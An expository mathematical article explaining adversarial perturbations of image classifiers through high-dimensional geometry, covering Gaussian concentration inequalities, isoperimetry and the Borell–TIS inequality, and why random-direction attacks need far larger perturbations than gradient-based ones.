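# Concentration of measure and low-dimensional adversarial attacks in high dimensions

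## Adversarial perturbations and distances in high dimensions

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong answer. Most research deals with image classifiers, which are neural networks that name the object in a photograph. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that recognises a panda in one image but returns a different answer for a copy that looks identical to a human.

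To a network, an image is a long list of numbers, and so a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Distances and angles behave oddly in such spaces. The best-known example is concentration of measure, which means that a quantity barely varies if it depends on many independent random variables but not too strongly on any one of them. Since 2018, several groups have used this to argue that small harmful perturbations must exist. It also appears in arguments that an attacker can find them with little computation, for instance by trying random directions. Whether an attacker can do so depends on what they know about the network and which changes they can make.

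### Classifiers and perturbation budgets

An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point x in a space of d = 3,072 dimensions. Photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection, usually enter a network at 224 × 224 pixels, which gives d = 150,528.

With two classes, a classifier is a function f that assigns a number to every point x. The sign of f(x) gives the class, and the points where f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary. With more than two classes, the network computes one score per class and picks the highest. Then f is the predicted class's score minus the score of one other class, and the attacker looks for the other class whose boundary is nearest.

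A perturbation is a vector δ that the attacker adds to x. The size of δ must not exceed the attacker's budget ε, and the attack succeeds if f(x + δ) and f(x) have opposite signs. Definitions of success differ slightly. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), x has an ε-adversarial example if some point within distance ε gets a label other than the true one, so an image that the classifier already gets wrong counts without any perturbation. Requiring a change in the predicted class is stricter and more useful for comparing attackers.

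The size of a perturbation δ is measured with a norm. The l2 norm, written ‖δ‖, is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The two can differ enormously in high dimensions, because a vector in d dimensions with every coordinate equal to ±a has l∞ norm a and l2 norm a√d. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to an ImageNet photograph by moving every coordinate by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. With √d ≈ 388, this invisible change has an l2 norm of about 2.7.

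### Lengths and angles

A standard Gaussian vector g has d independent coordinates, each following the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its squared length ‖g‖² is a sum of d terms that average 1, so it has mean d, and its standard deviation is √(2d). Taking the square root shrinks the spread, so the length is √d, give or take about 0.7, however large d is. Vershynin (2025), in *High-Dimensional Probability*, describes the result as a thin shell. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all Gaussian vectors have lengths between 53 and 58. Almost none lie near the origin, even though the probability density is highest there, because that region has so little volume.

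Dividing g by its length gives a unit vector u that is equally likely to point in any direction. If we rotate the space so that a fixed direction v becomes the first axis, the cosine of the angle between u and v is the first coordinate of u. The squares of the d coordinates of u sum to 1 and, by symmetry, have equal averages, so each averages 1/d. The cosine therefore typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d.

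| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension d | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Typical length of a Gaussian vector, √d | 55.4 | 388.0 |
| Typical cosine with a fixed direction, 1/√d | 0.018 | 0.0026 |
| Angle with that cosine | 89.0° | 89.85° |
| Size of cosine that 95% of random directions stay below | 0.035 | 0.0051 |

Vershynin proves that the probability of a cosine of t or more is at most 2 exp(−t²d/2), which shrinks exponentially as the dimension d grows. For CIFAR-10, the probability of a cosine of 0.1 or more, meaning an angle of 84 degrees or less, is below one in two million.

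Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, turn this into a first argument about classifiers. In their example, points are chosen at random on the unit sphere and the true class is the sign of the first coordinate, so a classifier that uses this sign is always correct. When d = 3,072, the first coordinate of a typical point has size about 0.018, which is roughly the point's distance from the boundary, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. A very small push along the first axis is therefore enough to change the class, but a push of the same length in a random direction typically moves the first coordinate by only 0.0003.

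### Linearisation and the distance to the boundary

Real decision boundaries have complicated shapes, and the usual way to get a grip on them is to linearise. The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of the d partial derivatives of f at x. For a smooth f and a small δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ.

The inner product on the right equals ‖∇f(x)‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the perturbation. Suppose f(x) is positive. The attacker wants to bring it down to zero with the shortest possible δ, and so makes the cosine equal to −1 by moving straight against the gradient. The length that this takes is

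r = f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖,

with |f(x)| in place of f(x) on the negative side of the boundary. If f(x) = 2 and the gradient has length 4, the boundary is 0.5 away. Under an l∞ budget the best move is different. The attacker shifts every coordinate by the same amount, each in its own harmful direction, and the distance becomes |f(x)| divided by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates.

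The formula for r is exact when f is linear, because the boundary is then flat. Otherwise it is an estimate, and sometimes a poor one. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − x² has value 0.99 and slope −0.2 at x = 0.1, so the formula gives a distance of 4.95 to the boundary. The boundary is actually at x = 1, only 0.9 away. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) handles curvature by taking the step given by the linear formula, computing a new gradient at the new point, and repeating until the class changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. The result may not be the shortest perturbation, but its length is a low upper bound on the true distance. The perturbations averaged 0.19% of the length of the image vector for GoogLeNet on ImageNet, and 2.3% for a CIFAR-10 network with an 11.5% test error.

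The Lipschitz constant L gives a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. L is the largest ratio between the change in a function's output and the change in its input, so the boundary must be at least |f(x)|/L away from x. Unlike the gradient formula, this bound holds for any shape of boundary, but L is determined by the steepest place anywhere in the space and may have little to do with how f behaves near a given image.

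### Jacobians, singular values and the operator norm

A gradient describes one output, but networks usually have many outputs, and their hidden layers have even more. The Jacobian J is the matrix of first derivatives of all these outputs, with one row per output and one column per input coordinate. A small perturbation δ changes the outputs by approximately Jδ. When there is only one output, J is the gradient written as a row.

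For example, suppose J is the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), so that a perturbation δ = (δ₁, δ₂) changes the output by (3δ₁, 4δ₁ + 5δ₂). The unit vector (1, 1)/√2 produces the change (2.12, 6.36), which has length 6.71. The perpendicular unit vector (1, −1)/√2 produces (2.12, −0.71), which has length 2.24. These are the largest and smallest lengths that any unit vector can produce, and they are the half-axes of the ellipse that Jδ traces as δ moves around the unit circle.

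These two numbers are the singular values of J, and the two input directions are its right singular vectors. A larger matrix has more singular values, each of which is the stretching factor for one of a set of perpendicular input directions. The operator norm ‖J‖ is the largest singular value, here 6.71, so a perturbation of length ε changes the linearised output by at most ε‖J‖.

In this example, the squared stretch averages (45 + 5)/2 = 25 over all directions, so a random direction typically gives a stretch of about 5, three quarters of the maximum. In thousands of dimensions, how close a random direction comes to the maximum depends on how many of the singular values are large. A one-row Jacobian has a single nonzero singular value, ‖∇f(x)‖, and every direction at right angles to the gradient has no effect. A large stretch may also fail to fool the classifier, because a perturbation can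 move the outputs a long way while raising the score of the correct class.

Research on adversarial examples has used operator norms from the start. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) bounded the operator norm of each of the eight layers with weights in AlexNet, an early image network, and found values from 2.75 to 11. The product of these bounds is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. For AlexNet, it is nearly 800,000, ignoring the normalisation layers. Such a large bound proves very little, because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the one that the next layer stretches most. The paper notes that large bounds do not show that adversarial examples exist, although small bounds would rule them out.

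### From Lévy's sphere to adversarial examples

The study of concentration of measure is much older than neural networks. The French mathematician Paul Lévy studied how sets on a sphere grow when one adds every point within a given distance, and showed that among sets that cover half the sphere, the hemisphere grows most slowly. In high dimensions, adding the points within even a small distance of the hemisphere covers nearly the whole sphere. In the early 1970s Vitali Milman developed this idea into a general tool for studying spaces with a norm. The modern definition, which *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses, is similar. It considers any set with probability at least one half, adds all points within distance ε, and measures how much probability can remain outside. Where measure concentrates, that remainder falls very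 quickly as ε grows.

Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples in a 2013 paper; Shafahi and colleagues also credit work by Battista Biggio and others from the same year. The discovery was puzzling because networks that did well on new images failed on images almost identical to them. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples might have extremely low probability and yet lie close to virtually every image, much as rational numbers lie close to every number. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simpler explanation. They argued that the network is almost linear near an input, so thousands of tiny changes, each in the harmful direction, add up to a large change in the output.

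In 2018, three papers applied concentration of measure to adversarial examples. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. One network made no errors on 20 million random points, but a gradient search still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. They also proved that if a model misclassifies a fixed small share of the sphere in d dimensions, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most of order 1/√d. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi assumed that a smooth function generates images from Gaussian noise, and derived an upper bound on the robustness of any classifier. Shafahi and colleagues proved similar limits for data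 on the sphere and in the cube of images with pixel values between 0 and 1, provided that no class is too concentrated in a small region.

That proviso matters a lot because photographs are nothing like uniform noise. Shafahi and colleagues themselves concluded that the distribution of the data, more than its dimension, is the main cause of vulnerability. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice.

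### What the attacker knows

Theorems of this kind establish that a harmful perturbation exists within a given distance, but not that a particular attacker can find it. The worst-case perturbation is the most damaging one of size at most ε in any direction. Computing or approximating it normally requires the gradient, and therefore access to the network or a good substitute.

Other attackers are more limited. One who knows nothing about the classifier can add a vector of length ε in a random direction. A low-dimensional adversary can choose freely within a subspace of dimension k much smaller than d. For example, an attacker who can alter only a fixed square of 50 × 50 pixels in an ImageNet photograph has k = 7,500 and d = 150,528. Another type computes a direction from a matrix of derivatives and uses it on many images. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal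 adversarial perturbations*, did this with the Jacobians of hidden layers. They used only 64 images to build single perturbations that changed the predicted class for more than 60% of a set of 50,000 images. This percentage is the fooling rate, the share of inputs whose predicted class a given attacker can change within the budget ε.

The first experiments suggested that the direction of a perturbation matters a great deal. Szegedy and colleagues attacked a small network trained on MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits with d = 784. Perturbations averaging 0.065 per pixel, computed for each image, fooled the network every time. Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3, more than four times the size of the computed perturbations, caused errors on 4.3% of the images.

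Random perturbations also did little to defend a network when used in training. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an MNIST network with a gradient-based method that moved each pixel by 0.25, and the network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images. Training on images with random changes of ±0.25 per pixel left the error at 86.2%, while training on the gradient-based perturbations reduced it to 17.9%. Bastounis and colleagues accordingly warn that purely random attacks are not a sufficient stress test for an AI system.

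An attacker who does not know the worst direction, or is not free to use it, generally needs a larger perturbation to reach the boundary. Dividing the length of that perturbation by r gives a natural measure of how much strength the attacker loses. Random directions are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, which suggests a ratio of order √d, at least where the boundary is flat and the attacker gets a single try. √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for one from ImageNet. If the ratio were near 1, the restriction would barely weaken the attacker, and a network that withstands random noise would be close to safe.

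## Why a Lipschitz function of a Gaussian vector is almost constant

Most arguments about random attackers start from one inequality. Let f be a function of d variables with Lipschitz constant L, and let G be a standard Gaussian vector in d dimensions. Then for every t > 0,

P(|f(G) − E f(G)| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/2L²),

where P stands for probability and E for the mean. The dimension d does not appear in the bound, which is the same for ten variables as for the 150,528 of an ImageNet photograph. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, count this among the most important results on concentration of measure.

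Two independent Gaussian vectors in d = 3,072 dimensions are typically about √(2d) ≈ 78 apart, so the Lipschitz condition alone would allow f to change by about 78L between them. Yet f is within 3L of its mean for at least 97.8% of draws.

"Almost constant" therefore means that the fluctuations are small compared with L√d, though not necessarily in any other sense. For example, the function f(x) = x₁ has L = 1 and mean 0, and its standard deviation is 1 in every dimension. The average of all d coordinates has L = 1/√d, so its standard deviation is about 0.018 when d = 3,072. Ledoux (2019), in *Four Talagrand inequalities under the same umbrella*, quotes Talagrand, who calls a variable "essentially constant" when no single input has much influence on it, which is true of the average but not of x₁.

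### The length of a Gaussian vector

The length f(x) = ‖x‖ has L = 1, because the triangle inequality implies that the lengths of two vectors differ by at most the distance between them. The mean length of G lies between √(d − 1) and √d, or between 55.42 and 55.43 for d = 3,072. With t = 3 the bound is 2 exp(−4.5) = 0.022, so the length of G is within 3 of its mean, roughly between 52.4 and 58.4, with probability at least 97.8%. In 150,528 dimensions the interval has the same width but is centred at 388.

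To locate the mean, Bandeira and colleagues use a companion result, the Gaussian Poincaré inequality:

Var f(G) ≤ E‖∇f(G)‖².

The gradient of the length is a unit vector everywhere except at the origin, so the variance is at most 1. The variance also equals E‖G‖² − (E‖G‖)², and E‖G‖² = d, so (E‖G‖)² ≥ d − 1. The Poincaré inequality only weakly limits the probability of large deviations. With Chebyshev's inequality, it bounds the probability of a deviation of at least 6L by 1 in 36, while the concentration inequality gives a bound of about 3 in 100 million.

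Even the stronger bound is loose for this function. The length has a standard deviation of about 0.71, so it deviates from its mean by 3 or more in about 2 draws out of 100,000. But the bound must hold for every function with L = 1, including f(x) = x₁, which deviates by 3 or more with probability 0.27%.

### A proof by rotation

Kabluchko (2026) gives a short, complete proof of a slightly weaker version in *Central limit theorems for conic intrinsic volumes and Wiener chaos analysis*, crediting the underlying inequality to Gilles Pisier and the proof to Bernard Maurey. The proof bounds the mean of exp(λ(f(G) − E f(G))) for a positive number λ. If this exponential moment is not too large, values of f(G) far above its mean must be rare.

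Let G′ be a second Gaussian vector, independent of G. Averaging f(G′) over G′ gives E f(G). The exponential function is convex, so the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials (Jensen's inequality), and therefore

E exp(λ(f(G) − E f(G))) ≤ E exp(λ(f(G) − f(G′))).

Now connect the two vectors by a rotation. For an angle θ between 0 and π/2, define a position and a velocity:

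G_θ = G sin θ + G′ cos θ,
V_θ = G cos θ − G′ sin θ.

The path starts at G′ and ends at G. Each coordinate of G_θ and V_θ has variance sin²θ + cos²θ = 1, and the covariance between matching coordinates is sin θ cos θ − cos θ sin θ = 0. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance means independence, so at every angle the position and the velocity are independent standard Gaussian vectors. On a straight line from G′ to G, by contrast, the position and the velocity are correlated everywhere except at the midpoint.

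Differentiating f along the path and adding up the changes gives

f(G) − f(G′) = ∫ ∇f(G_θ)·V_θ dθ, with θ running from 0 to π/2.

The size of this inner product does not depend on the dimension. The gradient depends only on the position, and the velocity is a Gaussian vector independent of the position. Given the position, their inner product is therefore a one-dimensional Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖∇f(G_θ)‖, which is at most L. Multiplying the velocity's length, about √d, by L would give a much larger estimate, because it ignores that almost all of the velocity is at right angles to the gradient.

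The interval of angles has length π/2. Applying Jensen's inequality to the average over θ gives

E exp(λ(f(G) − f(G′))) ≤ average over θ of E exp((π/2)λ ∇f(G_θ)·V_θ).

A Gaussian variable Z with mean 0 and standard deviation s satisfies E exp(aZ) = exp(a²s²/2). Every term in the average is therefore at most exp(π²λ²L²/8), and so is the original exponential moment. By Markov's inequality,

P(f(G) − E f(G) > t) ≤ exp(−λt + π²λ²L²/8).

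The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4t/(π²L²), where it equals exp(−2t²/(π²L²)). Applying the same argument to −f gives the same bound for the lower tail. The proof uses the gradient of f, which exists except on a set of probability zero because f is Lipschitz, so kinks such as the one in max(0, x) don't affect the result.

This version requires t to be π/2 ≈ 1.57 times as large to give the same guarantee as the sharp inequality. At t = 3L, it bounds the probability of a deviation this large in either direction by 32%, while the sharp bound is 2.2%. The factor π/2 is the length of the interval of rotation.

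### The sharp constant

The usual way to remove this factor goes through entropy. For a positive random variable Y, define

Ent(Y) = E[Y log Y] − E[Y] log E[Y].

This quantity is zero when Y is constant and positive otherwise, much like the variance. In 1975, Leonard Gross proved the logarithmic Sobolev inequality, or log-Sobolev inequality for short, which bounds it by the gradient:

Ent(h(G)²) ≤ 2 E‖∇h(G)‖².

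Lerasle's *Lecture Notes* (2019) build the proof from coin flips. If h takes the values a and b with probability one half each, calculus shows Ent(h²) ≤ (a − b)²/2. The sum of many small independent coin flips approaches a Gaussian variable, and the differences become derivatives, which proves the case d = 1. For larger d, the proof uses the sub-additivity of entropy, which means that the entropy of a function of independent variables is at most the sum of its average entropies in each variable separately. The squared partial derivatives then add up to ‖∇h‖², with no extra factor of d.

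What remains is Herbst's argument, named after Ira Herbst, who described it to Gross in a letter in 1975. The letter stayed unpublished, and according to Ledoux later papers revived the idea. Let ψ(s) be the logarithm of E exp(s(f(G) − E f(G))), for s > 0, and take h = exp(sf/2) in the log-Sobolev inequality. The gradient of h is (s/2) exp(sf/2) ∇f, so

Ent(exp(sf)) ≤ (s²/2) E[‖∇f‖² exp(sf)] ≤ (s²L²/2) E exp(sf).

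Dividing both sides by E exp(sf) turns the left-hand side into sψ′(s) − ψ(s). Dividing by s² as well turns it into the derivative of ψ(s)/s, which is therefore at most L²/2. Since ψ(s)/s tends to 0 as s tends to 0, it follows that ψ(s) ≤ s²L²/2. Markov's inequality with s = t/L² then bounds the probability of each tail by exp(−t²/2L²).

Bandeira and colleagues reach the same constant without using entropy. They start from an exact formula for the covariance of two functions of G, as an average of inner products between the gradient of one at G and the gradient of the other at a partly resampled copy of G. They apply it to f and exp(λf), with f shifted so that its mean is 0. If M(λ) denotes the mean of exp(λf), the formula gives |M′(λ)| ≤ |λ|L²M(λ), and integration gives M(λ) ≤ exp(λ²L²/2).

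Houdré (2024), in *A Covariance Representation and an Elementary Proof of the Gaussian Concentration Inequality*, proves the result for Gaussian vectors with any covariance matrix Σ. The largest value of ∇f·Σ∇f then replaces L². For independent noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, this means replacing L with σL.

The constant 1/2 in the exponent is the best possible. When f is linear, f(G) is a Gaussian variable with standard deviation L, so its tails fall off like exp(−t²/2L²), apart from a factor that varies much more slowly.

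### How fast a set grows

Concentration also has a geometric form. Let A be a set of points that contains G with probability μ, and let A_t be the set of all points within distance t of A. Write Φ(a) for the probability that a one-dimensional standard Gaussian variable is at most a, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that

P(G ∈ A_t) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t).

Equality holds for half-spaces. If A consists of the points with x₁ ≤ a, then μ = Φ(a), and A_t consists of the points with x₁ ≤ a + t. Every other set with the same probability grows at least as fast. *Cheeger's isoperimetric problem for Gaussian mixtures* (2026) credits the inequality to Christer Borell and, independently, to Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson, who found it in the mid-1970s.

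The table gives the smallest probability that A_t can have. It is valid in every dimension.

| Probability of A | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84.1% | 97.7% | 99.9% | 99.997% |
| 10% | 38.9% | 76.4% | 95.7% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 37.2% | 75.0% | 95.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 13.8% | 46.4% | 81.9% |

In 3,072 dimensions, a typical standard Gaussian vector has length about 55, so a distance of 4 is about 7% of its length. Yet at least 95% of draws lie within that distance of any given set with probability 1%. So if a classifier gets 1% of draws wrong, at least 95% of draws are within distance 4 of an adversarial example, meaning a point that the classifier gets wrong.

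The inequality also follows from a more general one, the Ehrhard–Borell inequality, which *Discrepancy Theory* (2026) describes as perhaps the most important of its kind. For two sets A and B and a number λ between 0 and 1, let λA + (1 − λ)B be the set of all points λa + (1 − λ)b with a in A and b in B. Then

Φ⁻¹(P(λA + (1 − λ)B)) ≥ λΦ⁻¹(P(A)) + (1 − λ)Φ⁻¹(P(B)).

Suppose B is a ball of radius R = t/(1 − λ) around the origin. As λ approaches 1, the set on the left approaches A_t. R grows without limit, and Φ⁻¹ of the ball's probability grows like R, so the last term approaches t. The limit is the isoperimetric inequality.

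Concentration around the median takes only a few lines from here. Let m be a median of f(G), and let A be the set where f ≤ m, which has probability at least one half. Within distance t/L of A, the value of f is at most m + t. Since Φ⁻¹(1/2) = 0,

P(f(G) > m + t) ≤ 1 − Φ(t/L) ≤ ½ exp(−t²/2L²).

The same bound holds for the lower tail, so the probability of deviating from the median by more than 3L is at most 0.27%, which is exactly the value for a linear function. Integrating the tail probabilities also shows that the mean and the median differ by at most L/√(2π), about 0.4L, so either will do for most purposes.

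### The version for the sphere

Sudakov, Tsirelson and Borell derived the Gaussian inequality from Lévy's theorem on the sphere, using the fact that the first d coordinates of a random point on a sphere of radius √N are nearly independent Gaussian variables when N is much larger than d. Among sets of equal probability on the sphere, caps (the parts that a flat cut slices off) grow the least when all points within a fixed distance are added. A hemisphere is a cap of probability one half. For d = 3,072, adding all points within 3 degrees of any set that covers half the sphere leaves at most about 0.2% uncovered.

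For functions, the result is very similar to the Gaussian one. If f has Lipschitz constant L on the unit sphere in d dimensions and u is a random direction, then

P(|f(u) − E f(u)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−c d t²/L²),

where c is a positive constant that does not depend on f or d. Bandeira and colleagues state it for a sphere of radius √d, the typical length of a Gaussian vector, and in that form d disappears again. Shrinking the sphere to radius 1 shrinks the fluctuations from order L to order L/√d. For the linear function v·u, with v a fixed unit vector, this gives back the typical cosine of 1/√d between a random direction and a fixed one.

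An attacker who adds a perturbation of length ε in a random direction u changes the classifier's output to f(x + εu). As a function of u, this output has Lipschitz constant εL, so it varies by only about εL/√d from one direction to another. With L = 4, ε = 0.5 and d = 3,072, the variation is about 0.036.

### Conditions that the inequality needs

The Lipschitz condition is essential. A classifier's score may satisfy it, but the predicted class does not, because it jumps at the decision boundary. If the class is the sign of x₁, half of all Gaussian draws land in each class, however large d is. A Lipschitz constant can also be too large to be useful. The bounds that Szegedy and colleagues computed for the layers of AlexNet only limit L to about 800,000, and with that value the inequality guarantees almost nothing about the network's scores. The Poincaré inequality may still help, because it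 uses the average squared gradient rather than the steepest slope.

Some functions without a finite L still concentrate, but less strongly. For example, the squared length ‖G‖² has a standard deviation of 78 for d = 3,072, or 2.6% of its mean. Its gradient, 2G, is unbounded, and the mean of exp(λ‖G‖²) is infinite for λ ≥ 1/2. Far from the mean, the tail therefore falls roughly like exp(−t/2), much more slowly than a Gaussian tail. Functions that grow faster can lack even a finite mean, as exp(x₁²/2) does.

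The distribution of the variables matters as much as the function. *Entropies, convexity, and functional inequalities* notes that when a distribution satisfies only a Poincaré inequality, the same kind of argument gives tails of the form exp(−ct). With heavier tails, f can become more spread out as the dimension grows. For example, let the coordinates be independent Cauchy variables, whose density falls off only like 1/x², and let f be their sum divided by √d, so that L = 1. The sum of d such variables has the same distribution as d times one of them, so f(x) is √d times as spread out as a single coordinate. That factor is 55 when d = 3,072, whereas for Gaussian coordinates it would be 1.

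Bounded variables avoid heavy tails, but Talagrand's concentration inequality for independent bounded variables assumes that f is convex as well as Lipschitz. A standard example shows why convexity is needed. Let each of 3,072 coordinates be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let A be the set of such points whose coordinates sum to at most 0, and let f be the distance to A. This function has L = 1 and is zero at half of the points. But if a point's coordinates sum to S > 0, the nearest point in A differs from it in S/2 coordinates and is √(2S) away. Since S is often around √d ≈ 55, about one point in six is more than 10 away from A. The function is not convex, because A consists of separate points.

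For arbitrary independent variables, Lerasle gives a different bound. If changing the i-th variable alone can change f by at most c_i, the probability that f exceeds its mean by more than t is at most exp(−2t²/(c₁² + … + c_d²)). This holds even for heavy-tailed variables, because the condition limits how much even an extreme value can change f.

The bound also depends on the coordinates being independent. If they are all copies of a single Gaussian variable, their sum divided by √d has a standard deviation of √d. Houdré's version handles this case correctly because the covariance matrix raises the quantity that replaces L² from 1 to d. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so a result for independent noise applies to noise added to the image, not to the image itself.

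### Maxima over a set

Many quantities in this subject are maxima, for example the largest effect that any permitted perturbation can have. It may seem that picking the most extreme of many random values would make the outcome less stable, but a maximum of linear functions is Lipschitz too. Let T be a set of unit vectors and define

h(x) = the largest value of v·x over all v in T.

If w is the vector in T that attains the maximum at x, then h(x) = w·y + w·(x − y) ≤ h(y) + ‖x − y‖ for any other point y. Swapping x and y gives the reverse inequality, so L = 1 no matter how many vectors T contains. If no vector attains the maximum, the same argument works with the least upper bound, or supremum. The concentration inequality then gives

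P(|h(G) − E h(G)| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/2).

This is the Borell–TIS inequality, named after Borell and after Tsirelson, Ildar Ibragimov and Sudakov. Its general form covers any family of Gaussian variables with mean 0 and a finite expected supremum, with the largest variance in the family, σ², replacing L². To prove it for a finite family, we can write each variable as a_i·G for some vector a_i. Its variance is ‖a_i‖², so the maximum has a Lipschitz constant of at most σ, the length of the longest a_i. The theorem is correct, but Lerasle's proof uses the operator norm of the matrix with rows a_i instead of this length and wrongly equates the two. For a hundred copies of one standard Gaussian variable, that norm is 10, while σ is 1.

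The inequality limits how much h(G) fluctuates around its mean, but the mean can be almost anything between 0 and √d, as these examples for d = 3,072 show.

| Set T of unit vectors | What h(G) is | Mean of h(G) |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed vector | A single Gaussian variable | 0 |
| The 3,072 coordinate axes | The largest coordinate of G | At most 4.0 |
| All unit vectors in a fixed subspace of dimension 300 | The length of G's projection onto the subspace | 17.3 |
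| All unit vectors | The length of G | 55.4 |

Bandeira and colleagues call this mean the Gaussian width of T, a measure of the set's size. The bound on the fluctuations is the same in every row. For random matrices, they similarly find that one parameter controls the typical operator norm and a second, never larger than the first, controls its fluctuations.

*Gaussian measures and Gaussian processes* (Tel Aviv University, 2005) notes that every norm is also a supremum of linear functions. Every norm of a Gaussian vector therefore concentrates. For example, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates has Lipschitz constant L = √d ≈ 55 and a mean of about 2,450.

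The fluctuations are sometimes even smaller than Borell–TIS guarantees. *Superconcentration, and randomized Dvoretzky's theorem for spaces with 1-unconditional bases* (2017) uses a variance bound of Talagrand's that improves on the Poincaré inequality when no single coordinate has much influence. For the largest coordinate of G, the i-th partial derivative is 1 when the i-th coordinate is the largest, which happens with probability 1/d, and 0 otherwise. Talagrand's bound on the variance is then C/(1 + ½ log d), where C is a fixed constant, so the largest coordinate becomes more predictable as the dimension grows.

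### Nearly constant does not mean nearly maximal

Concentration guarantees that random draws give nearly the same value of f. It does not guarantee that this value is anywhere near the largest one that f can take. Two classifiers show the difference. Both have the value 2 at an input x and Lipschitz constant L = 4, and the attacker's budget is ε = 0.5:

f₁(x + δ) = 2 − 4 v·δ, for a fixed unit vector v,
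f₂(x + δ) = 2 − 4‖δ‖.

For both f₁ and f₂, the worst-case perturbation of length 0.5 brings the score down to 0, and the scores under random perturbations of that length concentrate. For f₂, every direction is as bad as the worst, so a random perturbation also brings the score to 0. For f₁, in 3,072 dimensions, a random perturbation typically changes the score by 0.036 and leaves it close to 2. An intermediate case is 2 − 4‖δ′‖, where δ′ contains the first half of the coordinates of δ. Almost every random perturbation brings this score down to about 0.59, which is 71% of the way to the boundary.

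The concentration inequality depends only on L and d, so it is the same for all three functions. To see how a random attack compares with the worst case, we have to calculate the mean separately and compare it with the extreme value.

Borell–TIS similarly shows that a maximum is stable across draws of G, but not that it is easy to reach. In 3,072 dimensions, the largest value of v·G over all unit vectors v is close to 55.4 for nearly every draw of G. The vector that attains this value is G/‖G‖, so finding it requires knowing G. A unit vector v chosen without that knowledge typically gives a v·G of magnitude about 1.

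Concentration helps the attacker when the mean is close to the extreme value, because almost any random direction works, but it makes random search hopeless when the gap is large. With f₁, an attacker needs a direction whose cosine with v is at least 0.5 to achieve half of the worst-case change. By Vershynin's bound, the probability of drawing such a direction at random in 3,072 dimensions is less than 10⁻¹⁶⁶.

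## One random direction compared with the gradient direction

An attacker who moves straight against the gradient reaches a flat decision boundary after a distance r, the shortest possible. Suppose another attacker does not know the gradient and adds Gaussian noise of typical length s. Each coordinate of the noise then has standard deviation s/√d. Let v be the unit vector that points from the input straight at the boundary. The noise carries the input across exactly when its component along v is at least r. That component is a one-dimensional Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation s/√d, whichever way v points, so

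P(crossing) = Φ(−r√d/s).

The other d − 1 components only move the input parallel to the boundary. At s = r√d the probability is Φ(−1), or about 16%. It never reaches one half, because half of all directions lead away from the boundary.

| Length of the noise | CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 | ImageNet, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| 10r | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³²⁹ |
| 20r | 0.28% | 4 × 10⁻⁸⁴ |
| 55r | 16% | 10⁻¹² |
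| 100r | 29% | 0.005% |
| 388r | 44% | 16% |

An attacker might instead pick one random line through the input and move along it in either direction until the class changes. If the line makes an angle θ with v, the class changes at a distance of r/|cos θ|. The median distance over random lines is about 1.48r√d, which is 82r for CIFAR-10 and 575r for ImageNet. Alhussein Fawzi, Omar Fawzi and Pascal Frossard derived a factor of order √d for linear classifiers in their 2015 paper *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*.

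The same loss appears in the fooling rate over a population of inputs. *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) considers a linear classifier whose weight vector w has length 1, and an attacker confined to a subspace. With perturbations of length at most ε, the attacker can fool the classifier on every input whose distance to the boundary is at most ε times the length of w's projection onto the subspace. For a single random line, the projection has a typical length of 1/√d. If the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors and the boundary passes through the origin, the average fooling rate of a random line is (2/π) arctan(ε/√d). This rate reaches 50% at ε = √d, so in 3,072 dimensions the perturbation must be about as long as the input. An attacker using the gradient direction reaches 50% at ε = 0.67.

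### Trying many directions

A random attacker can also make many attempts. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, study perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball of radius s around the input, with s at least r. They prove that each draw crosses a flat boundary at distance r with probability at most

½(1 − r²/s²)^(d/2).

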